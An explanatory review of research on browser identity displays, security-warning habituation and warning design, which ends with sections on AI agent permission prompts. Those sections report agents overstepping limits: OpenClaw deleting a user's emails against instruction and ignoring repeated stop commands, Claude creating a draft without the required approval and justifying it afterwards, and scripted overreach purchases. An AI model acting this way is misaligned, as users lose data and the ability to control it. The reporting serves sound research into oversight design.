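Apple removed company names from Safari's address bar in 2018. Chrome and Firefox then moved them into the information panel, and by 2020 no major browser showed them in the address bar (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, 2025). The EU has since decided that browsers must show verified identities again. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), which is in force, covers qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs). Providers under EU supervision issue these certificates to link a website to a person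 or company. Browser makers must recognise them and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way (Dikshit and colleagues, 2025).

The technical standards came later, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025), and apply from 6 January 2027. Lindsay, whose company sells QWACs, says the browsers' duty starts that same month. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) announced support for the certificates from Firefox 153, which came out in July. Chrome's developers have written code to show QWAC details in the information panel, though Chromium's *VerifyQWACs* describes it as depending on an experimental setting.

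Browser makers objected mainly on security grounds. Biometric Update's *Mozilla steps up its attack on revising EU's eIDAS regulations* reports that Mozilla warned in 2023 that the proposed law could make people less secure and state surveillance easier. If a certificate authority issues a certificate to someone who doesn't control the domain, that person can impersonate the site and read its traffic. Browser makers protect users by refusing to trust careless or dishonest authorities, and they feared the law would take that power away. More than 500 scientists signed an open letter about the risks.

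The EU's reasons are trust and transparency, so that people can find out who is behind a website. In a statement that the European Parliament (2024) published with its resolution, the Commission said that browsers had to support QWACs solely to display the owner's identity. The 2025 rules let browser makers continue to secure connections as they think best, and let a site keep its ordinary certificate for encryption and attach a separate one for identity. In principle, this answers much of the security objection, although Dikshit and colleagues found that many arguments on both sides still depend on how the law is implemented.

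The evidence about users still counts against the EU's new display. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) objected that years of experience had shown little benefit from displaying more security information. Dikshit and colleagues knew of no official guidelines on what the new display should look like. They also note that the identity checks behind a QWAC range from about as strict as those for EV to considerably weaker, so the same label could cover very different levels of assurance.

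Putting the name in a panel would make it even less visible than the old EV display. In the Chrome experiment, only 0.45% of the people who saw no company name in the address bar opened the panel during the two weeks. The figure may differ with Chrome's new icon. A verified name might still be worth having because someone who has been cheated can use it to find out whom to complain about or sue, even if they never looked at it beforehand.

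### Verified agents, tools and connectors

Lindsay suggests that AI agents could revive interest in website identity. Software can check a certificate on every visit, so nobody has to notice that a name is missing. But the agent would still have to identify which company its user meant. If someone told it to pay Stripe, it could find valid certificates for both the Delaware and Kentucky companies. To choose correctly, it would need to compare the registration details with an already trusted record.

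Users also have to decide whether to trust the agent and its tools, including connectors, which link it to outside services such as an email account. A "verified" badge on a connector could mean that someone confirmed the publisher's legal identity, confirmed only that the publisher controlled a certain domain, or reviewed the code. Users who know who published a connector still don't know what it will do with their email, and a code review covers only the version reviewed.

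The studies described here tested browser displays, and their results may not apply to these badges. Connecting a tool to an email account is a more deliberate step than opening a web page, so people may look at the badge more carefully. They may also think it certifies more than it does, as they did with the padlock. A proper test would offer people both safe and harmful tools, with badges on some of each, and record which ones they connected and what they thought the badge certified.

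## Why do people dismiss security warnings?

People often overlooked the padlock and the verified company name. A warning that interrupts them is harder to miss, but they can still click through it, and how often they do varies widely. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 analysis of over 25 million warnings in everyday browsing, reports that people continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings but 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

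People may dismiss a warning because they don't understand it, because they have seen so many that they no longer pay attention, or because they reasonably judge it to be a false alarm. These explanations lead to different predictions. If misunderstanding is the cause, people who understand a warning should obey it more often. If repetition is the cause, people should obey less often as they see more warnings, then pay attention again when one looks new. If people are weighing the risk, they should obey more often when the harm is more likely or more serious.

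### People may not understand the warning

A browser displays a certificate warning when it can't confirm that it has reached the right site. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have forgotten to renew the certificate. For *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues surveyed over 400 web users about these warnings and then watched 100 people encounter them in a laboratory. Participants logged in to their bank and looked up a book in a university library's catalogue, and a warning appeared at both sites. Each group of 20 saw a different warning. Three of the warnings came from existing browsers, and the researchers designed the other two.

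When Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 showed a warning, 36 of 40 people continued to the bank's website and 39 of 40 continued to the library's. Hardly anyone treated the two sites differently, though people who understood the warning had good reason to. An intercepted bank login could cost someone their savings, while an intercepted catalogue search would reveal very little.

Fewer people continued past Firefox 3's warning, 11 of 20 at the bank and 12 of 20 at the library. But continuing required clicking through several screens, and the warning deterred people about equally at both sites. This suggests that people stopped because of the effort, not because they understood the danger better. As in Schechter and colleagues' classroom study, some participants may also have continued because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task.

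Survey respondents who understood that a certificate belonged to a different domain were less likely than other respondents to say they would continue to the site, while those who understood that a certificate had merely expired were more likely to say so. Better understanding can therefore improve people's judgement without making them obey more warnings overall.

Android's permission warnings failed at an earlier stage, because users often didn't look at them. The system used to list what an app could do, such as read text messages, on the last page before installation. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and found that 17.5% remembered looking at the permissions when they last installed an app. The researchers also watched people install a coupon app on their own phones. Of the 24 whose attention they could classify, four looked at the permissions,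 ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten didn't know that the page listed them, so clearer wording could not have helped that last group.

People also understood the permissions poorly. Only 8 of 302 people (2.6%) correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones. By that strict standard, people got 21% of the questions right, though 53% of their answers included at least one right option.

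Some of the wording was misleading. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". About 32% of the people asked about it thought it let an app charge their credit card, while 35% knew it let the app place calls. People who said they had looked at permissions scored higher on the quiz than those who hadn't, but they still got only 30% of the questions right.

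Three of the ten people who knew about the permissions but didn't look at them said they used to look but had stopped. Felt and colleagues suspected warning fatigue, because about 90% of apps triggered a permission warning.

### People may have stopped paying attention

Habituation is the decline in attention to a message that someone sees repeatedly. Researchers had often inferred it from people's behaviour, but Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling with further viewings.

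In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed habituation for longer, over five consecutive days. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner while a device tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 warnings four times each. Half kept the same appearance, and the other half varied, with changes such as a red background or a zoom effect. The researchers also mixed in pictures of ordinary software, including some new ones each day, to separate habituation from tiredness. Each image stayed on screen for three seconds, and participants rated how severe each warning was.

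On the first day, people's eyes rested on each warning an average of 9.1 times. The average fell to 8.1 on the second day and 7.4 on the fifth, a total drop of 19%. Within a day, the count fell by about 0.76 between the first and fourth viewings, but about half of that loss (0.37) was recovered by the next day. The eye-tracking data suggested that this overnight recovery shrank during the week, but the brain scans didn't confirm it.

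Someone who has read a warning ten times may need only a glance to recognise it, so looking at it less doesn't necessarily mean ignoring it. People also don't normally see 160 warnings a day inside a scanner. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a field experiment in which 102 students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. The students used an app store that the researchers had secretly built, which showed them an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day. Just over a third of the warnings included something plainly risky, such as recording from the microphone at any time or selling the students' browsing data.

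The students had passed a quiz on which permissions were risky, and their instructions told them not to install apps that asked for these. At first they refused 87% of the risky apps, but by the end only 64%. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the figure fell to 55%. In that group, each further warning lowered the odds of refusal by about 2.7%, a small change that compounded over some 70 warnings.

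Misunderstanding can't easily explain this decline, because in a survey at the end the students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average. They might have grown tired of looking for another app every time they refused one, or noticed that the risky apps did them no obvious harm. But other students, who did the same chores and had the same uneventful experience, saw warnings whose appearance kept changing, and they still refused 76% of risky apps at the end. Both groups had started at 87%, so the final 21-point gap between them is probably due to habituation, with students paying less attention to warnings that always looked the same. Boredom, or a belief that the apps were harmless, could explain the 11 points that even the group with changing warnings lost.

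The analysis covered only apps with risky permissions, so we can't tell from it whether students also became less likely to refuse safe ones. If they did, part of the decline came from a growing reluctance to refuse any app, and their d′ fell by less than we would infer from the percentages.

### People may be right to ignore it

A person who dismisses a warning may simply be making a sensible choice. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users reject much security advice because following it would cost them more than it saves. Write ΔCost for the yearly effort of following the advice, Δp for how much it reduces a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H for the harm a victim suffers. The advice is worth following only if

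ΔCost < Δp × H

Herley applied this to the advice that people should inspect web addresses to avoid phishing. An estimated 0.37% of users fell victim each year, and Herley assumed that each spent ten hours sorting out the damage. That averages 2.22 minutes a year across all users. Even if the advice prevented every case, following it would have to take less than 0.36 seconds a day to be worthwhile. Someone who spent one minute a day on it would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times what the average user lost to phishing.

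Counting the stolen money changes the result very little. Herley estimated American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or about 33 cents per adult online, and noted that banks usually refunded the victims.

Certificate warnings did even worse. Herley found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that close to 100% of them were false alarms, so a user who dismissed every one would nearly always have been right. Phishing sites didn't trigger the warnings because most used no certificate at the time, and the rest used valid ones.

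*A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) points out that if someone believes a warning is mistaken, showing it again makes the browser seem less trustworthy and does nothing for security. But some people change their minds, so a browser that remembers a decision forever could make one mistake permanent.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Whether a warning is worth obeying depends on how large the loss from an attack would be and who would bear it. Suppose one certificate warning in 10,000 marks a real attack, and obeying a warning means spending ten minutes finding another way to do the task. If the user's time is worth $15 an hour, each warning obeyed costs $2.50.

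| Who would lose, and how much | Expected loss avoided by obeying one warning | Cost of obeying it |
|---|---|---|
| The user loses $500 | $0.05 | $2.50 |
| The user loses $100,000 | $10 | $2.50 |
| The user loses $500 and their employer loses $1 million | $0.05 for the user, $100 for the employer | $2.50 |

In the first row, obeying the warnings costs 50 times as much as it saves. It would be worthwhile only if at least one warning in 200 were real. The warnings in the second row are just as unreliable, but obeying them saves four times as much as it costs. That ratio understates the benefit, because an average treats one person's ruin as equivalent to many people's small inconveniences. For the same reason, it makes sense for people to pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fire.

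Users can't learn from experience which row they are in. Someone who sees 50 of these warnings a year would meet a real attack about once every 200 years, whether that attack would cost them $500 or $100,000. Almost everyone would conclude that the warnings are safe to ignore, including those who could lose $100,000.

The third row is a conflict of interest. Dismissing the warning makes sense for the employee but is bad for the company. Similarly, a bank customer who expects a refund has less reason to be careful, although the bank still pays. Herley tried to avoid this problem by comparing costs and benefits across the whole population, but that approach can't explain one user's selfish choice.

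The false-alarm rate also depends on how people respond to warnings. Herley observed that attackers preferred having no certificate to risking a warning. If everybody dismissed certificate warnings, attackers would have less reason to avoid them, and more of the warnings would be real. Warnings therefore help partly by deterring attacks, a benefit that an individual user never sees. Herley acknowledged that a false-alarm rate near 100% didn't mean browsers could do without certificates.

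Finally, obeying every warning costs much more than reading every warning. In the example, ten seconds of reading costs about four cents. If reading always revealed which warning was real, the benefit would about cover the cost even in the first row. But reading can reveal this only if the warning contains something that distinguishes an attack from an expired certificate and the user understands it.

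### Are people really weighing the risk?

Herley inferred users' reasons largely from their behaviour. But someone who weighs a warning and decides to ignore it behaves the same way as someone who clicks through without reading it. To tell them apart, researchers need to see whether people respond differently when the risk differs.

Some evidence suggests that whether people dismiss a security warning depends partly on whether they have visited the site before. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, 2014) found that Chrome users continued past about a fifth of malware warnings on average, but they consistently obeyed warnings about sites they had never visited and responded less predictably to warnings about familiar ones. If people were dismissing warnings purely out of habit, their history with the site should have made little difference.

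That doesn't mean they judged well. A good record is some evidence that a site is honest, but criminals can infect an honest site, and its regular visitors may then be the people most likely to dismiss the warning. *Examining the Adoption and Abandonment of Security, Privacy, and Identity Theft Protection*, a 2020 study of security habits, describes related overconfidence in some participants, who overrode antivirus warnings because they believed they knew enough to tell which sites were safe.

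The most direct evidence on people's reasons comes from *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings in the field* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018). The researchers surveyed over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as real warnings appeared, asking why they had obeyed or ignored them. This avoided artificial laboratory tasks and the memory errors of a later survey. People gave many reasons, which varied with the situation, and the researchers found no single dominant failure such as habituation. They concluded that improving warnings further would mean correcting various smaller misunderstandings, each specific to certain situations.

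This counts against the idea that people dismiss browser warnings mainly without thinking, but it can't rule out that some people have become habituated to them. People can't easily report that they failed to take in a warning, and someone who clicked out of habit may make up a sensible reason when asked. Those in the greatest hurry were probably the least likely to answer a survey.

The same caution applies to Harbach's *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, which surveyed 25,706 Chrome users about the prompts that appear when a website requests access to, for example, their location. Most respondents gave a rational reason for their decision. Data from over 100 million Chrome installations showed that people most often ignored or dismissed the prompts about location and notifications.

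The studies may disagree about habituation because some messages appear more often than others. The students in Vance and colleagues' study saw several similar warnings every weekday, and Android users saw one with nearly every app. Reeder and colleagues studied browser warnings, which most people probably see much less often and which browser makers had already improved. Habituation therefore probably matters more for frequent messages, which could include an AI agent's approval prompts. The role of habituation may also differ for newer browser warnings, such as those that appear before any site without HTTPS. In *HTTPS-Only Modes*, Davitt and Murdoch found little or no research on how people react to those.

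A single dismissal can also have several causes. One participant in the Android study had worried about apps that asked for their location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many apps asked for it. This looks like habituation, but it was partly sound reasoning, since a request that nearly every app makes is poor evidence that any particular app is malicious. But a common request can still expose something private, and the participant had stopped considering whether each app needed their location.

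## Which changes to web warnings improved what people did?

A design that makes people more cautious can be a clear success for phishing warnings, which are nearly always right, so users only have to obey them. The same design can be a doubtful success for certificate warnings, because most of them are false alarms. People who obey every certificate warning give up many harmless visits, so they need help telling dangerous sites from safe ones.

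### Interrupting people

Whether a phishing warning interrupted people mattered a great deal. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) asked 60 people to buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent a fake email that appeared to come from the same shop, saying the order would be cancelled unless the customer followed a link. All but two people clicked at least one of the links.

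Nine of the 10 people whose browsers gave no warning entered their details on a fake site, as did 9 of the 10 who got Internet Explorer's passive warning. Nine of the 20 who got Internet Explorer's full-page warning entered their details, compared with none of the 20 who got Firefox's interruptive warning.

The researchers grouped people by the browser they already used, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But people's comments suggest why Internet Explorer's full-page warning did worse than Firefox's. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with 4 of 20 in the Firefox group. Internet Explorer showed a similar page for expired certificates, and people had learnt to ignore that page.

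Many of those who obeyed the warnings still misunderstood the attack. About a third of the people who left the fake sites thought they would lose their orders, because they still believed the email. When the researchers asked 25 participants where the link had come from, only three realised that the sender had nothing to do with Amazon or eBay.

All the warnings in this study were correct, so the study couldn't show whether people would have overruled a mistaken one. That matters little for phishing warnings because, according to *Alice in Warningland*, they are almost never false alarms.

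### Warnings in everyday browsing

That paper, by Akhawe and Felt, also challenged the belief that everyone ignores warnings. The table shows how often people continued past real warnings in May and June 2013.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People obeyed five of the six warnings more often than not. The pessimism about warnings had come largely from laboratory studies of older ones. When other researchers repeated Sunshine and colleagues' study, over 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through.

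The gap between Chrome and Firefox in how often people dismissed certificate warnings was only partly due to design. By default, Firefox saved a decision to continue, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who continued to the same misconfigured site nine times would add one dismissal to Firefox's figures and nine to Chrome's. Chrome also didn't let people continue past the warning at some important sites, so its figures left out cases where they might have been more careful.

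In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested the effect of design by showing randomly chosen Chrome users a copy of Firefox's certificate warning. (SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS.) Over ten days in 2013, they recorded 130,754 warnings across seven designs. People continued past 56.1% of the Firefox-style warnings and 67.9% of Chrome's own. The researchers estimated that design accounted for between a third and a half of the difference between the two browsers in how often people continued past warnings.

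Several changes that seemed sensible had almost no effect. Adding a picture of a policeman to Chrome's warning left the rate at 68.9%, and a picture of a criminal lowered it only to 66.5%. Requiring a second click didn't help much, since 98% of people who clicked once also clicked again. The researchers suspected that Firefox's warning worked better because of its wording, layout or default button.

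### Chrome's redesign

Chrome's next redesign showed that layout mattered much more than wording. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues described rewriting the certificate warning and changing its appearance. The old text said that the site's certificate came from "an entity that is not trusted by your computer's operating system". The new heading was "Your connection is not private", followed by one sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit card details.

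The researchers called the new layout "opinionated design", meaning it used visual cues to promote the recommended choice. The old page had given leaving and continuing equal prominence. On the new one, a bright blue button took people back to safety, and the link to continue appeared only after they clicked a plain "Advanced" link.

For a month, the researchers randomly assigned users of Chrome's pre-release editions to different versions of the warning, with over 4,000 warnings per version. People obeyed 30.9% of the original warnings, 32.1% of those with the new text in the old layout, and 58.3% of those with both the new text and the new layout. When Google released the redesign to everyone, the share of warnings people obeyed rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% about four months later, so novelty alone can't explain the gain.

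Understanding improved much less. In a separate survey with 7,537 responses, the researchers asked some people what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email. With Chrome's old text, 37.7% correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over "Your computer might get malware". With the new text, 49.2% did, but guessing between the two options would have scored 50%.

Other participants saw a warning for a bank's website and said what information a hacker might see. Only 18% chose bank statements alone, the same as with the old text, while 65% thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer. With either text, people rated an attack as more likely at a bank than at a film site, which is sensible because a warning at a film site is more likely to come from a badly configured certificate.

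The field data can't show whether people became better at recognising attacks, because the researchers didn't know which warnings signalled real attacks. If nearly all certificate warnings are false alarms, as Herley argued, the share of warnings that people obey is close to the share of false alarms that they obey.

Suppose again that one warning in 10,000 marks a real attack, and that the redesign increased the share of warnings people obeyed equally for real and false ones. Chrome recorded about 20 million warnings in the first weeks after the release. If people obeyed 25 percentage points more of them, they would avoid about 500 attacks but also abandon about 5 million harmless visits. At the earlier cost of $2.50 per warning obeyed, the change is worthwhile only if the average attack does more than $25,000 of damage, including losses to employers and others.

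Felt and colleagues would have preferred people to understand the warning rather than just obey it. Their earlier paper gave two reasons to encourage obedience anyway. Caution is safer because neither users nor browsers can easily tell an attack from a misconfigured site, and losing visitors gives a site's owner a reason to fix the certificate.

Someone who obeys a warning without understanding it depends on the browser's recommendation being right. They can't tell when it is wrong, and they may not recognise the same danger in a program that doesn't recommend a choice.

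### Making people look at the suspicious detail

*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence on judgement because it tested both harmless and suspicious cases. The researchers recruited people online to review three games. The third game's site, which the researchers secretly ran, showed what looked like a Windows dialog asking people to install Microsoft's Silverlight software. The dialog named the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft". In all, 2,277 people reached the dialog.

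Some versions of the dialog drew attention to the publisher's name. One printed it in yellow on black. Others disabled the install button until the user retyped the name or swept the mouse across it. In one of these, a yellow highlight first moved from the button to the name. The table shows how often people declined to install the software. The d′ values are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Dialog | Declined "Miicr0s0ft" | Declined Microsoft | d′ |
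|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 37% | 0.06 |
| Name in yellow on black | 61% | 35% | 0.64 |
| Sweep the mouse across the name | 64% | 44% | 0.50 |
| Moving highlight, then sweep | 68% | 33% | 0.93 |
| Retype the name | 68% | 40% | 0.70 |

With the ordinary dialog, people could barely tell the fake publisher from the real one, Microsoft. The moving highlight and sweep led many more people to reject the fake without making them more likely to reject Microsoft, so their judgement improved. Each percentage is based on about 80 to 110 people, so each d′ could be off by roughly 0.4, which makes the ranking of the four devices unreliable. The improvement from the sweep alone was not statistically significant.

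In a second experiment, a changed permission dialog made people more cautious but no better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. A game asked 573 people for permission either to store a harmless cookie or to access every file on their computer. In one version of the dialog, a highlight moved to the requested permission and people had to wait ten seconds before they could agree. They refused access to their files 81% of the time, up from 49% with the ordinary dialog. But they also refused the harmless cookie 76% of the time, up from 43%, and d′ was nearly the same (0.16, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary dialog). The groups who had to wait had only 37 and 34 people. In the first experiment, a highlight with a five-second wait had raised d′ to 0.73, so waiting may sometimes help, but a longer wait isn't necessarily better.

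People can retype a name without noticing what is wrong with it. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) tested a way to check what users believe, with 2,673 people who played employees handling company email. Before opening a link in an email, they had to select, highlight or type the domain they thought they were visiting. People confused by a deceptive address tended to answer incorrectly, which triggered a warning. Because the warning appeared mainly after a mistake, seeing it was itself evidence that something was wrong.

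Another approach is to put the warning where people are about to click. Email programs often display a coloured banner at the top of a suspicious message, some distance from the dangerous link. In *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019) tested warnings beside the link. Some appeared when people moved the mouse over the link. Others disabled the link, so people had to click the full address inside the warning to continue. The study had 700 participants aged 20 to 71, according to a summary on the website WordDisk.

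Warnings near the link deterred people more effectively than banners or full-page browser warnings, according to *Anti-Phishing Warnings in Email Inboxes*, Petelka's own overview of this research. But the 2019 experiment didn't put warnings on any harmless links, so some or all of the gain could have come from people being more cautious about links in general. *Restricting the Link*, a 2025 follow-up by Petelka, Berens and colleagues, examined disabled links and short delays. The overview reports that a short delay can also deter people from clicking.

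In a phishing simulation covering 7,044 email accounts at a German university hospital, spam filtering and warnings inside the emails were among the most effective of 11 measures. Disabled links and full-page warnings had mixed but promising effects.

### Did the gains survive repetition?

A design feature that works the first time may fail once people are used to it. In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had 872 people dismiss the same dialog repeatedly, in most cases for two and a half minutes. The emphasised line at first showed only how many dialogs they had dismissed, then changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early.

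About 14% of people who saw the ordinary dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Yellow-on-black text had worked well on people seeing it for the first time, but now it did no better, at 15%. The rate rose to 58% when people had to sweep the mouse across the instruction, and 74% when they had to retype it. The first sweep took a median of 37 seconds, and later ones took under five.

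Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated a 2014 version of the experiment and again found an advantage for sweeping, though a smaller one. After 20 dialogs, 37% of people who had to sweep followed the new instruction, compared with 15% of those with the ordinary dialog. The 2014 figures were 55% and 21%.

People had little at stake in these experiments, which may have made them careless. Busse and colleagues ran another version with 1,236 people, some of whom could earn up to 50 cents for accepting properly signed messages but would lose it all if they accepted one from an unknown signer. The people offered this bonus made wrong choices less often than those with no bonus, by 12 to 14 percentage points.

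Varying a warning's appearance has the best evidence of a lasting effect. Using brain scans and mouse tracking, Anderson and colleagues found that people habituated more slowly to warnings that kept changing. In the three-week field experiment by Vance and colleagues, described earlier, students whose warnings changed were still refusing many more risky apps at the end, though the effect on d′ is unknown.

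This seems to conflict with the Chrome experiment, in which new pictures made almost no difference. The results probably differ because of how often people saw warnings. The students saw nearly five a day, while most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month. Varying a warning's appearance can restore attention lost through repetition, but people who rarely see warnings have less lost attention to restore.

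### Four features to test on AI agents

The more successful warnings tended to be rare and specific, appear at the point of decision, and make the safe choice the default. No study varied all four features separately, so the effect of each is best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers can also test on agents.

Part of the evidence that warnings work better when they are rare comes from how Chrome users treated different certificate errors. They continued past 81.8% of warnings about unrecognised issuers, the most common kind, and dismissed these faster. They continued past only 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates, which were about a third as common. The two errors differ in other ways, so frequency may not be the cause. To test this with an agent, researchers could mix the same harmful requests with either a few harmless ones or many. If rarity helps, d′ should be higher with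 fewer harmless requests.

A specific warning shows the detail that separates a harmful case from a harmless one, as the publisher's name did. That detail should be visible without an extra click, because people clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings. An approval prompt that shows a payment's recipient and amount should therefore produce a higher d′ than one that shows only that the agent is trying to make a payment.

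Researchers could test placement by showing the same information either in the prompt or earlier, in the agent's plan. If placement matters, d′ should be higher when the information is in the prompt.

A safe default, such as a prominent "Don't send" button, should make people refuse more actions, both harmful and harmless, while leaving d′, their ability to tell the two apart, about the same. If so, it will be most useful when software has already found good evidence that an action may be harmful. On a prompt that appears before every email, it would mostly stop harmless emails.

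## What does a user see when an AI agent acts?

Yan (2026) wrote a simulated day of agent actions for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of people without software backgrounds. In the simulation, a user with an upcoming trip asks an agent to find the confirmations in their inbox, book a $35 ride to the airport and let their roommate know. Yan also scripted overreach, in which the agent goes beyond what the user asked for by trying to add $12 of travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass and read the user's bank transactions.

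The user may see up to five kinds of signal during such a task. Some describe limits on the agent. A limit is enforced if software outside the AI model stops the agent from crossing it, and only stated if it depends on the model following its instructions or its own earlier output.

| Signal | Example | Who writes it | Enforced or stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Search inbox, book ride, message roommate" | The agent | The steps are usually just stated, but software may restrict the agent to certain sites |
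| Approval prompt | "Pay $35 for this ride?" | The agent or the software that runs it | Enforced if software blocks the payment until the user answers, stated if the agent merely has instructions to ask |
| Trace (a running record of steps) | "Opened inbox. Opened ride site." | Software records the actions, and the agent writes any commentary | Neither, because it describes actions without limiting them |
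| Passed check | "This action fits your request" | A second model or ordinary software | Enforced if failing the check blocks the action |
| Closing summary | "Your ride is booked" | The agent | Stated |

### The same task in different products

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, can begin with a plan that lists the websites it will use and the approach it will take. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that once the user approves the plan, Claude carries it out independently but still asks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file. The guide also says Claude won't depart from the plan without permission, but doesn't explain what would stop it. Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) describes a design for Google's Chrome agent in which the browser restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task. An AI model helps decide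 which sites are relevant, but the agent can't override the browser's restrictions.

The products differ most at payment. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases, so the user has to complete the payment for the ride. Google's agent always asks before opening a banking or medical site on a fixed list, but before a purchase or message it "will try to pause", in Parker's words. This second safeguard depends on the system recognising that a step is a purchase. Even if a prompt appears, it may not show that the agent has overreached. If the insurance was a ticked box on the booking page, the user might see only a total of $47.

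Users may also see few prompts or none. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that one version of the agent's side panel automatically approves actions by default. Claude then screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs the user's approval.

Chrome's agent shows a work log as it works, and the user can pause it or take over. A separate model checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto it. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, which protects it from prompt injection, where an agent treats text planted in a page, file or message as instructions. Such checks run in the background, so a user may notice them only when one fails.

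### Settings that promise more than they enforce

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex. Where an agent had permission settings, they gave it access to a test email account or a folder and tried tasks under each setting. They then withdrew the access and checked whether the agent had lost it.

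Claude's "Needs approval" setting didn't always make it ask for approval. With the setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and later said it had inferred permission from the user's request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times. An unwanted draft does little harm, but users had no way to make Claude ask every time, since the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". In Cowork, users couldn't use the app to withdraw access to a folder, because old sessions kept their permissions when reopened.

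ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail freely. OpenAI's help page says the agent asks for confirmation of "high-impact actions" and must be supervised on certain sites. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI decides which actions need confirmation and opening Gmail isn't one of them.

Michael and Roesner concluded that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or automated review that users can barely see or control. Academic proposals often enforce rules more firmly. Twelve of the 21 rely on ordinary software or the user's own decisions, rather than an AI, to judge whether an action breaks the rules. But only six clearly let users change permissions later, which most of the commercial agents allow. The researchers couldn't inspect the commercial products' code, and companies may have fixed some faults since.

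### "Confirm before acting"

An agent can break a limit that is merely stated, as a case cited by Yan shows. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting her emails anyway.

In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explained that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of a long session so that it fits within the model's text limit. Her instruction disappeared. From her phone, she asked what the agent was doing, then told it three times in three minutes to stop, but it carried on. She had to run to her computer to shut the agent down. The agent then admitted breaking the instruction and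 promised it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, but this promise was no better enforced than the instruction had been.

If software had blocked every deletion until Yue clicked a button, it wouldn't have mattered what the model remembered. The successful test couldn't distinguish an instruction from an enforced limit, because the two look the same as long as the model follows the instruction.

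Other users have had similar trouble. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, mostly from the software site GitHub, in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The reports include confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. In 56 of them the model failed to follow the user's instructions, and in 28 of those the instructions had dropped out of its working text, as Yue's did. Zhong and colleagues note that a better model alone can't solve that problem. People rarely post about an agent that behaved well, so these reports show how agents fail but can't be used to estimate how often.

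### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Even an enforced approval prompt can be useless. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a sound decision. One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In another case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file and got a prompt showing a long chain of shell commands.

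The two prompts fail for different reasons. An expert could work out what the chain of commands would do, so a plain-language description might help everyone else. But nobody can tell from "python3 setup.py" whether the file is safe, because the prompt looks the same either way. A user with no other information would have a d′ of zero, however carefully they read the prompt.

Everyday tasks raise the same problem. Agents work by calling tools, which are operations that outside services provide, and Yan notes that a tool's technical name often doesn't convey its consequences. A request to run "update_booking", for instance, could mean changing a seat or buying insurance. No central authority checks that tools match their descriptions.

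Software can reveal effects that a command hides. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lists the files an agent's changes affect and holds those changes until the user accepts them. When agents could see this information after each command, they noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 test tasks. These tests measured the agents' judgement, not the users'. The file system also can't undo some harms, such as an attacker reading a password.

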